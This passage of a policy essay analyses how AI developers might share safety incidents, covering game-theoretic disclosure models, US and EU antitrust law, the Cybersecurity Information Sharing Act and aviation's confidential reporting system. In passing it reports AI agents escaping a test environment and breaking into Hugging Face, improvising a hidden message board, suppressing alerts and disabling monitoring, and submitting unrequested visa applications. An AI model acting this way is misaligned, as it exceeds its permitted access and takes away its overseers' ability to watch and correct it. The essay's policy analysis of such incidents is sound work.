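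Incident sharing is a prisoner's dilemma if each firm always does better by concealing in a single round, but all the firms would be better off if everyone disclosed. If a firm loses L by reporting an incident and each of the other firms gains G from the report, the second condition requires G to exceed L/(N − 1), where N is the number of firms. In a group of six, such as the Frontier Model Forum, each of the five recipients would need to gain only slightly more than a fifth of what the reporting firm loses.

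Firms can't directly see what a competitor has left out, so Naghizadeh and Liu allow for errors in both directions. An observer occasionally suspects an honest firm, and detects a concealing one more than half the time. In one version of the model, an independent monitor such as a government agency or a research group publishes its assessment of every firm. In the other, at least three firms form their own suspicions and tell one another. A firm's statements about others don't affect its own future rewards or punishments, so it gains nothing by lying. In both versions, firms that care enough about the future can sustain almost full disclosure.

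This proves that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't show that any particular exchange would work. Naghizadeh and Liu leave open how much firms must care about the future and how this depends on the accuracy of monitoring. They also hold security spending fixed, so their model excludes the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues found.

### A worked example

A simpler version shows how the chance of detection and the harm from a leak interact. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the papers.

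Two developers each have one safety report they can send to the other per round. A developer gains b from receiving a report and loses c by sending one, where b is larger than c. If both send, each gains b − c. But each avoids losing c by withholding, whatever the other does, so in a single round both withhold and gain nothing.

Now suppose the exchange continues indefinitely. The discount factor d is the weight that a developer gives to the next round compared with this one, so with d = 0.9 a benefit next round counts for 90% of the same benefit today. If a developer withholds, the other finds out with probability q and ends the exchange for good. Withholding saves c today and puts all the later rounds at risk. Those rounds are worth d(b − c)/(1 − d) in today's terms. A developer will keep sharing if q times that amount is at least c, or:

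q ≥ c(1 − d) / ((b − c)d)

If b = 10, c = 4 and d = 0.9, the future exchange is worth 54. A developer would risk losing it to save 4 only if the chance of discovery were below 4/54, or about 0.07, so even poor detection is enough to keep both developers sharing.

If a report also has a 5% chance of leaking into a lawsuit or a political attack in which the sender loses 100, the expected loss from sending rises by 5 to 9. Each round of mutual sharing then yields a gain of 1 instead of 6, so the future exchange is worth only 9, exactly what a developer saves by withholding. The threshold for q is therefore 1, which means sharing holds only if the other developer catches every concealment.

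| Chance that a report leaks | Expected cost of sending (c) | Detection needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.11 |
| 2% | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3% | 7 | 0.26 |
| 4% | 8 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 9 | 1.00 |
| 6% | 10 | Sharing cannot hold |

The formal case for insulation is that the risk of a leak both increases what a developer gains by withholding and reduces the value of the exchange it would lose if the other developer found out. The share of concealments that must be caught therefore rises steeply with that risk. Legal protections could help by making a leak less likely or less damaging. In the example, reducing the chance of a leak from 5% to 2% means the developers need to catch only one concealment in six.

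The size of the effect depends on how close the cost is to the benefit. If each report were worth 20 instead of 10, the same 5% risk would raise the threshold only to 0.09. So the example supports insulation when the feared penalty is large compared with what firms learn from one another, but nobody has measured either for AI developers.

False alarms make sharing harder to sustain. If each developer has a 5% chance per round of wrongly concluding that an honest partner has concealed something, and ends the exchange when it does, the original threshold of 0.07 rises to about 0.20. Permanent expulsion is a crude punishment when evidence is this unreliable. In Naghizadeh and Liu's two-firm example, the exchange continues after a firm comes under suspicion, but that firm expects somewhat less from later rounds and the other expects more.

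De-identifying reports reduces the harm from a leak, but it also prevents members from seeing who has stopped contributing. A sharing body could solve this problem if its staff knew which firm sent each report and removed the name before passing it on. The staff would then monitor contributions, and members would have to trust them with the names.

### How well the model fits AI developers

The theory has had little testing even in cybersecurity. Laube and Böhme's 2017 survey of this research, *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, found that many theoretical papers assume sharing is beneficial and that empirical validation is often missing. AI development also differs from the model's assumptions in several ways.

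The model assumes that both developers send a report in every round, but serious incidents are rare. If a developer has an incident to report only once every five rounds, the discount factor between reports drops from 0.9 to about 0.59, and the detection threshold rises from 0.07 to 0.46. Exchanging routine material as well can help. A developer that receives new jailbreaks from its competitors every month has more to lose if they catch it hiding an incident.

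Incidents also differ greatly in severity. Suppose the developers in the example normally send reports that cost 4, and one has an incident that would cost 50 to disclose. The future exchange is still worth 54, so that developer will withhold unless the chance of discovery is at least 0.93. If disclosure would cost more than 54, it will withhold even when discovery is certain. A voluntary exchange might therefore work well for minor flaws but fail for the incidents that other developers most need to hear about. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, recommends a combination that would fit this pattern, with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary database of anonymised reports at NIST.

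A company's size could make it more or less willing to share. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A company that large probably sees more incidents than a small competitor, so it would give more than it gets. If the reports it receives are worth 5 and it still loses 4 by sharing its own, its threshold is 0.44. A small developer that receives reports worth 20 would have a threshold of only 0.03. Gal-Or and Ghose instead predict that large firms are more willing to share, but only if customers reward them for it. A sharing body with unequal members may have to offer the largest ones something besides reports, such as influence over its rules.

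Some incidents become public whatever the developer does, as the Hugging Face break-in did, so telling competitors about them does it little extra harm. For a near miss inside a private test, the chance of discovery is close to zero, and the assumption that observers detect concealment more than half the time looks far too high. Insurers might see some of what competitors can't, though a near miss rarely leads to a claim. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, and pool their incident data.

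A developer may not know that it has an incident to share. Anthropic found its three break-ins only when it searched its old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. In the models, silence means concealment, but a silent firm may not have looked. If disclosure would hurt a firm, it also has less reason to look. Monitoring between competitors will not reveal an incident that the developer itself has not found.

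Anthropic then published what it found, which casts doubt on the assumption that firms always benefit from concealment. Gal-Or and Ghose note that a firm may report a breach to show customers that it takes security seriously. Naghizadeh and Liu include this benefit in their model but assume that the costs outweigh it. That assumption may not hold for a developer that sells itself partly on safety.

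Finally, a developer may gain customers from a competitor's accident, because a company that stops using one developer's agents after a break-in may buy from another. If a competitor's accident would bring in customers worth 1 on average, a developer that prevents the accident by sharing a report loses that amount. This raises the cost of sharing in the worked example from 9 to 10, and developers stop sharing.

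But the same company might decide that no developer's agents are safe enough, and legislators might restrict the whole industry. Each developer then has a reason to prevent its competitors' accidents. Shared reputation of this kind is the usual explanation for cooperation among nuclear operators. In the example, if a report spares its sender an average of 3 in shared blame, the sender's net loss falls from 9 to 6 and the detection threshold falls from 1 to 0.17. Cutting the chance of a leak from 5% to 2% would have the same effect. If a report spared its sender more than 9, developers would share even in a single round, without detection or punishment.

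Gal-Or and Ghose come closest to modelling this. In their model, sharing can raise confidence in both firms' products, but they don't include blame for an accident. It is unclear which effect is stronger for AI. Shared reputation also gives developers a joint interest in keeping an incident from the public. It encourages them to warn one another in confidence, but the public may have good reason to want more than private warnings between developers.

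## Separation from commercial disputes

Competitors who meet to exchange safety information could use the same meetings to undermine a rival, shut out a newcomer or settle how fast to release new products. A sharing body has commercial insulation if it passes three tests:

- members do not use what they learn to compete;
- members do not use membership to exclude rivals;
- the exchange does not become an agreement on price, output or the pace of development.

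Antitrust law deals mainly with exclusion and with agreements between competitors, so it does little to stop a firm from mentioning a competitor's security flaw in a sales pitch. A sharing body has to prevent that through its own contract, as the Frontier Model Forum does with its list of permitted uses.

### What US antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a court first asks whether the firms agreed. If six developers read the same warning and each decides alone to delay a model, there is no agreement. But a court can infer one from the circumstances, for example if the developers told one another their plans and then all did the same thing.

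The court then asks what the firms agreed to do. Competitors who fix prices or jointly limit output normally break the law, whatever their reasons. When competitors only exchange information, courts are more lenient and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The outcome depends largely on what information they exchange and how many firms share the market.

An incident report should explain how an agent escaped from a test environment, but it should leave out the developer's release dates. A competitor that learns about the escape can check its own tests, but it learns nothing that would help it set prices. If the developer adds that it will hold back its next model until March, the competitor learns that it can delay its own model without losing customers.

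In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint statement on sharing cybersecurity information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, explains that the agencies considered properly designed sharing of technical material, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That assessment does not extend to information about prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans.

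According to the same analysis, sharing AI incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques is close to what the agencies accepted in 2014, while sharing information about model capabilities, release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation carries more antitrust risk. This is awkward for the Forum because its agreement covers "capabilities of concern", and competitors could learn how advanced a developer's work is from a warning that its new model can help build a biological weapon.

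The 2014 statement describes how the two agencies intend to use their discretion. Courts may find it persuasive but aren't bound by it, and it doesn't prevent a state or a private plaintiff from suing. A group of developers that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.

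*The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 newsletter article by aicentral, reports that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. One research centre proposed protecting joint research by firms with a market share of up to 25%. This would probably do little for the three companies that supply the models behind most deployments.

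### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress went further than the agencies in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) sets out the main protections:

- private firms may exchange cybersecurity information without antitrust liability;
- they are not liable for monitoring their own systems for security purposes, or for disclosing personal information related to a threat;
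- nobody can use freedom-of-information laws to obtain what they share;
- sharing does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection;
- federal agencies may use the information for cybersecurity and little else.

The Act also overrides conflicting state law. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes this as critical to firms' confidence that sharing won't bring ruinous lawsuits. The Act doesn't permit price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of price information, customer lists or plans for future competition. A release date would therefore be unprotected, even in a report that otherwise qualified for protection.

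Congress gave the Act a ten-year term and has since renewed it only for short periods.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed until President Trump signed a retroactive renewal |
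| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under that renewal |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

A longer renewal has broad support in both parties. However, Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants it to address concerns about free speech and has held it up, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep that provision. As of late November, the two chambers had not agreed on the bill.

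The lapses offer a rough test of whether legal protection matters. If firms share mainly because the law protects them, sharing should have fallen when the law lapsed. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says the 2025 lapse appears to have had a limited effect. This is weak evidence against the importance of protection, because it is an impression rather than a measurement, the lapse lasted only six weeks, and firms had good reason to expect a renewal. A permanent loss of protection might well have a larger effect, particularly on new exchanges whose members have no habit of sharing.

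At least one new programme, Gold Eagle, depends on the Act. It is a Treasury Department clearinghouse that brings companies and agencies together to find and patch vulnerabilities quickly as AI makes them easier to exploit. In July, industry associations told House leaders that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" if the Act lapsed, and that the administration had made clear that the programme relied on it.

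### Incidents without an attacker

The antitrust exemption covers "cyber threat indicators", "defensive measures" and help with cybersecurity threats. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat roughly as an action on or through a computer system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data. It defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify things such as a vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused.

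This wording does not require a human attacker. The break-in at Hugging Face was an unauthorised effort against another company's computers, though no person ordered it. OpenAI could therefore plausibly claim protection for telling competitors which weaknesses its agents exploited and how they left the test environment.

The rest of the case history is harder to fit into the definition. The agents' persistence at impossible tasks and the missed warning in May concern a model's training and a company's management more than a threat to a computer system. The twenty stray visa applications fit even less well, because the Claude model didn't need to defeat a security control to submit them. A model that misled its own users without affecting anyone else's systems would probably fall outside the Act altogether.

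So the Act seems to cover the part of a control incident that resembles hacking. It is less likely to cover the explanation of why the model acted as it did, which competitors often need most. Congress wrote the definitions long before companies deployed such agents, so a cautious company lawyer would probably advise leaving out anything the Act might not cover.

To fill this gap, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. They argue in Capitol Releases' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) that existing laws let companies share information about cyber threats, but that AI developers have no comparable framework for risks specific to AI.

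The bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Loss of control can happen without an attacker, so this exemption would cover many incidents that the 2015 Act may not. It might still not cover small incidents such as the visa applications, depending on how Congress defines "loss of control".

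By mid-September the Banks–Schiff bill had become part of the annual defence bill, a person familiar with the matter told Claims Journal. The House version would also add a definition of AI to the 2015 Act and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. Neither change would clearly make a misbehaving model count as a cyber threat under the Act. Lawmakers hoped to pass the defence bill by the end of 2026, Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

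### The position in the European Union

EU law applies more easily to informal coordination. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, and the European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat some exchanges of sensitive information, such as future prices, as violations even without proof of their effects. A purely technical account of an incident should raise few problems. Article 101(3) permits an exchange that restricts competition if the restriction is necessary for benefits that consumers share and enough competition remains. Firms have to judge for themselves whether an exchange meets these conditions, and EU law has no counterpart to the antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act.

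### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI systems. He asked for a limited antitrust waiver so that competing developers could talk to one another.

Accounts differ on what those talks would cover. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says Amodei wanted competitors to be able to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Incident reports would fit easily within the narrow waiver, but an agreement to limit the pace of development is the kind that antitrust law treats most severely.

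Sam Altman, by contrast, said on 14 September that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He cited airlines as an example of competitors that help one another with safety.

Antitrust officials mostly agreed, in less friendly terms, that existing law was sufficient. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

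Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering updating the 2014 guidance to deal with AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered to meet any developer with a concern and said that none had asked for a meeting. In early October, Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators and were seeking a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

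The Justice Department issued guidance on AI on 3 December. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a document about companies' internal controls and criminal liability, so it doesn't appear to be the antitrust update that Woodward had mentioned.

### Exchanging incident data and agreeing to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic could both be right if they had different activities in mind. Developers probably need no waiver to tell one another how an agent escaped. An agreement to slow development might need one, because these companies compete to produce faster and better models. According to Mondaq's analysis, each company may pace its own models for safety, but a coordinated slowdown raises greater concerns.

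A sincere belief that slower development is safer might not protect developers in court if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price for engineering work. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court said that Congress could exempt an industry for such a reason, but that a defendant could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The ruling gives developers who want to agree on a slowdown good reason to ask Congress for an exemption.

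On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and damages of three times their proven losses. According to Stan, the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, without internal documents or confidential witnesses, and doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* notes that no court has established the allegations.

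The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' support as acceptance. They also use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. If this argument succeeds, a company that openly asks whether its cooperation is legal may strengthen a later case against itself. The companies can reasonably reply that several people may publicly support an idea without committing to carry it out.

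The lawsuit could make developers more careful about incident reports, even though it does not concern them. A company's lawyers may worry that engineers who discuss an escaped agent with competitors will also discuss whether to delay the model. Mondaq's analysis recommends that companies define the collaboration narrowly, limit sensitive exchanges and continue to make their own decisions. For a sharing body, this could mean a fixed reporting form, a lawyer at meetings and a rule against discussing release plans, with each firm deciding alone how to respond to a warning.

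A sharing body can adopt these precautions without waiting for Congress. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they too think developers can hold safety talks if the talks are suitably structured.

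Existing law cannot guarantee companies protection from private lawsuits. The 2015 Act gives some protection where its definitions apply, and the Banks–Schiff bill would extend that protection. Updated guidance from the Justice Department would be easier to obtain but wouldn't stop a consumer from suing. The remaining risk from incident sharing looks fairly small, though a company facing treble damages may disagree.

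### The charge of a cartel

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American developers of seeking to form a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI has serious risks and needs guardrails, but he objects that a few dominant companies would write the rules for everyone else and decide how fast the technology develops.

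Gomez offers two historical comparisons. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria for others to qualify. By his account, 25 years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won a broad exemption from competition rules after arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers should control who could sell and repair them.

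Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises and would benefit if they failed to get a waiver. The danger in his comparisons is still real, because an incumbent can describe a barrier to competitors as a safety measure. His comparisons apply most directly to a body that sets standards or approves models, such as the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The newsletter aicentral makes the similar point that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market.

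Exchanging incident reports gives members less power over outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum cannot stop Cohere from releasing a model. But non-members learn about dangerous flaws later than members do, if at all, and customers may reasonably consider their products less safe. This disadvantage grows as the exchange becomes more useful. A sharing body could reduce it by publishing its entry requirements, admitting any developer that meets them, and sending urgent warnings to non-members as well.

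Exclusive access to a model would be a larger advantage. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected organisations use its Mythos Preview model to search critical infrastructure for security flaws, and members also shared technical information. An April ProMarket article cited by aicentral argued that the arrangement might violate the Sherman Act. The security purpose seems genuine, since attackers could use the same model, but members also received a powerful product that their competitors could not buy.

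Some of the Forum's members also have financial ties to each other. According to aicentral, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. An investor has less reason to exploit a weakness in a company it partly owns, which might make sharing easier. These ties also make it harder to persuade outsiders that the members decide independently.

### The model-copying case

The Forum's exchange had already come close to a commercial dispute in the spring. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum about Chinese competitors that copied their models.

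The copying method, called distillation, trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The smaller model can then reproduce many of the larger one's abilities at a much lower cost. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* notes that the technique is common in the industry. The American companies object to "adversarial" distillation, in which an outsider does this covertly and in breach of their terms of service.

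The first argument for including model copying in the Forum's work is that the Forum's agreement lets members share and use information about who is trying to manipulate a model. A copier that one developer has blocked can turn to another, so a warning from the first developer is useful to the second. Gekker and colleagues treat the theft of industry secrets as a security threat to AI, alongside tampering with training data. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington policy institute FDD, calls the copying industrial espionage.

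Copying also raises a safety concern, because a copied model may reproduce a dangerous ability without the original developer's safeguards. The American companies worry that imitations could threaten national security, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). How much this matters depends on whether copying transfers the most dangerous abilities, and the public reports give no evidence on that.

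The opposing argument is that the companies are protecting their revenue. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) cites US officials' estimate that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profits each year. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the effort as a defence of the companies' commercial edge against Chinese rivals that are eroding their pricing power. The effort targets competitors with cheaper products, none of which belongs to the Forum.

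Legal protection for this exchange is also uncertain. The 2015 Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only breach consumer terms of service. That exclusion might not apply to large-scale copying, which may involve business accounts or deception that goes beyond such a breach. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told an audience ten days after the Bloomberg report that his team monitored this kind of activity in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He declined to comment on the case itself.

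The exchange could also serve national interests. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bill Hagerty that would require the US government to identify the foreign entities behind illegal distillation. Information that the Forum's members collected to block an account could help the government identify those entities. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai refers to the "so-called" distillation risk and connects the American companies' complaints with their support for export controls on AI chips. Banks and Schiff presented their bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, although it would also protect reports about loss of control.

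The copying case therefore fits the Forum's written scope but at least partly fails the test that members do not use shared material to compete, because blocking a copier protects a developer's income even if the safety concern is sincere. The Forum could limit the problem by confining the exchange to technical signs of covert copying and barring members from using shared material to support lobbying or trade restrictions. It could also handle copying and safety incidents in separate programmes.

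The exchange may even have made the Forum's members more willing to share other things, because it gave them regular practice cooperating on a common interest, stopping copiers. But it harms relations with Chinese developers, who would have little reason to report an incident to a body that also collects evidence against them.

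## Separation from regulators and domestic politics

A developer that has settled its antitrust worries still has to ask who else will read its report. The argument for keeping a sharing body away from regulators and politicians has three premises:

1. The people nearest an incident know things about it that nobody else can find out.
2. They hold back if they expect punishment or bad publicity.
3. A body whose reports nobody can use against them removes that fear.

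If all three are true, such a body will learn more than a regulator would.

The claim about knowledge holds best for near misses. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruding agent's actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. But nobody outside OpenAI could have found the message board that its agents improvised in May. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked whether a laboratory that discovered such a problem in private would tell the world, notify the government in confidence, or quietly patch it. They proposed a voluntary national hub so that the confidential option would exist.

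The claim that fear keeps companies from sharing incidents is plausible, but its supporters mostly assert it without evidence. FDD (2026), for instance, predicts that companies will hesitate to share what they know with the Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse if doing so creates liability. Lawmakers can also remove only some of this fear, because a statute that protects companies from fines can't stop customers from leaving when they hear about an incident.

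### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation has tested this argument for half a century. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach while they were still far from the airport. The crew took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was too low for the high ground ahead. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. That crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to TWA.

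In spring 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme and offered limited immunity to people who used it. Pilots and controllers distrusted it because the agency reading their reports could also suspend their licences. The FAA accepted that a neutral party would do better, and that August it reached an agreement with NASA, which knew a great deal about flying and had no power over licences. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

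A pilot who makes a mistake sends NASA a form with a detachable strip for the pilot's name and contact details. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may telephone the pilot with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and sends it back, keeping no copy of the name. It also removes details that could identify the people or the airline before adding the report to a public database. If the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but can't order them to do so.

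The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having filed. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension under certain conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve an accident, a crime, or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person filed the report within ten days of the event, or of learning about it.

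A federal regulation separately bars the FAA from using the report itself for enforcement. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities with names attached.

The system received a few hundred reports a month in its early years and now receives roughly 100,000 a year, for a total of more than two million. These figures are strong evidence that people will report their own mistakes to a body that protects them, but weaker evidence about safety or how many mistakes people make, because the waiver rewards filing. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has good reason to file a report even if there is nothing new to learn from it.

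### How much the change of host explains

The change of host alone may not explain why reporting increased after the scheme moved from the FAA to NASA. The FAA's scheme had already offered immunity, but NASA added specialist analysts, a strict routine for removing names, and regular publications that showed people what their reports had achieved. The FAA's version also lasted less than a year, so nobody knows how it would have grown. Much of the later increase came decades after the move, when there were more flights and people could file online.

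A neutral host may not always be necessary. Since the late 1990s, many US airlines have run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which a committee from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA reviews each report. Pilots use these programmes heavily even though a regulator sits on the committee. When the programmes began, pilots had already seen the authorities keep their promises for twenty years.

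So the host probably matters most at the beginning, when there is no track record to support a promise of protection. AI developers are in that position now. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine cases from safety-critical industries, likewise treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of several decisions, along with how to handle near misses, where to set thresholds for mandatory reporting, and how reports are treated under the law.

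### From pilots to AI developers

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects individuals, who fear losing their licences, whereas most proposals for AI would protect companies. An engineer who sees an agent leave its test environment may fear the employer more than any regulator, and a safe harbour for the company wouldn't protect the engineer from retaliation. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A direct equivalent of ASRS would therefore accept reports from staff as well as from their employers.

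Reports are also much harder to de-identify in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have misread a particular chart, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. A useful report would make the developer even easier to identify because it has to describe the test, the model's tools and how the agent got out. Removing those details might hide the sender, but it would leave little for another laboratory to check. ASRS can publish a pilot's story almost intact, while an AI body would more likely have to publish patterns from several reports and keep the individual stories for a small, trusted staff.

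The conditions on immunity would also be hard to apply to AI. Under aviation's terms, the Hugging Face break-in would be an accident and get no protection, while the message board in May would probably qualify as a near miss. It is also unclear whether the break-in was inadvertent. Nobody at OpenAI intended it, but people there made it possible by choosing to run the internal research model with reduced safeguards for the test. A safe harbour for AI would need a rule for such cases, since developers often switch off safeguards on purpose to find out what a model can do.

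### The case against protection

Keeping incident reports confidential can leave victims and voters uninformed. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the public did not learn for nearly two months that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google spoke only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal. Although a confidential reporting body would not have caused either delay, it could make such delays seem acceptable, because a company could say that it had reported the incident to the proper place.

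Protection might also weaken deterrence. Developers pay for monitoring and isolated test machines partly because an escape could cost them money. If filing a report cancels that cost, they have less reason to prevent the next escape. ASRS limits this problem by excluding deliberate violations and people found in violation within the previous five years. A company that runs millions of tests would rarely go five years without a violation, so an AI scheme with the same condition would protect hardly anyone. Dropping the condition, however, might protect repeated carelessness.

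Secrecy can delay legislation too, because lawmakers set thresholds based on the incidents they know about. In November a panel of experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended wider incident reporting and an emergency power to shut down dangerous systems. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that he assembled the panel after high-profile cyberattacks by AI agents. He would have had little reason to do so if those attacks had stayed in a confidential database.

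Supporters of safe harbours reply that the law can protect a report without protecting other evidence of the event it describes. US law already does this for plane crashes. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, with its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a suit for damages, but plaintiffs may use the investigators' factual reports, question witnesses and examine the wreckage. Similarly, a court could refuse to admit an AI developer's letter to a sharing body while still ordering the developer to hand over its logs.

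This works when a victim or a regulator can learn of the event some other way. For a near miss in a private test, they usually can't. Nobody will demand the logs of an event they have never heard of, so protecting the report in effect shields the event itself from scrutiny.

Barring regulators from using protected reports as evidence would not stop them from using the reports as leads. A regulator that reads a protected report in March could use what it learned to demand the matching logs in April. A rule against using leads would prevent this, but the regulator would then have to show that every later investigation had an independent origin, and a developer could try to block a case by reporting early and broadly.

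Some of the most valuable material exists only in the incident report. Logs record what the agent did, but the report may contain the only honest analysis of why a team ignored a warning. A developer that expects to lose protection for this analysis can choose not to write it. There is a good case for protecting this kind of analysis, provided that the developer must preserve the logs and tell anyone its agents have harmed.

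### The California lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and related incidents. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, and seeks an injunction and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions two examples that Bonta cites. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at any other developer could reasonably conclude that disclosing such problems gives the other side evidence in a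 lawsuit.

OpenAI published these findings even though it knew regulators would read them, so fear of punishment does not always keep developers silent. They may still disclose less than they know. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public while telling investigators of more than 80.

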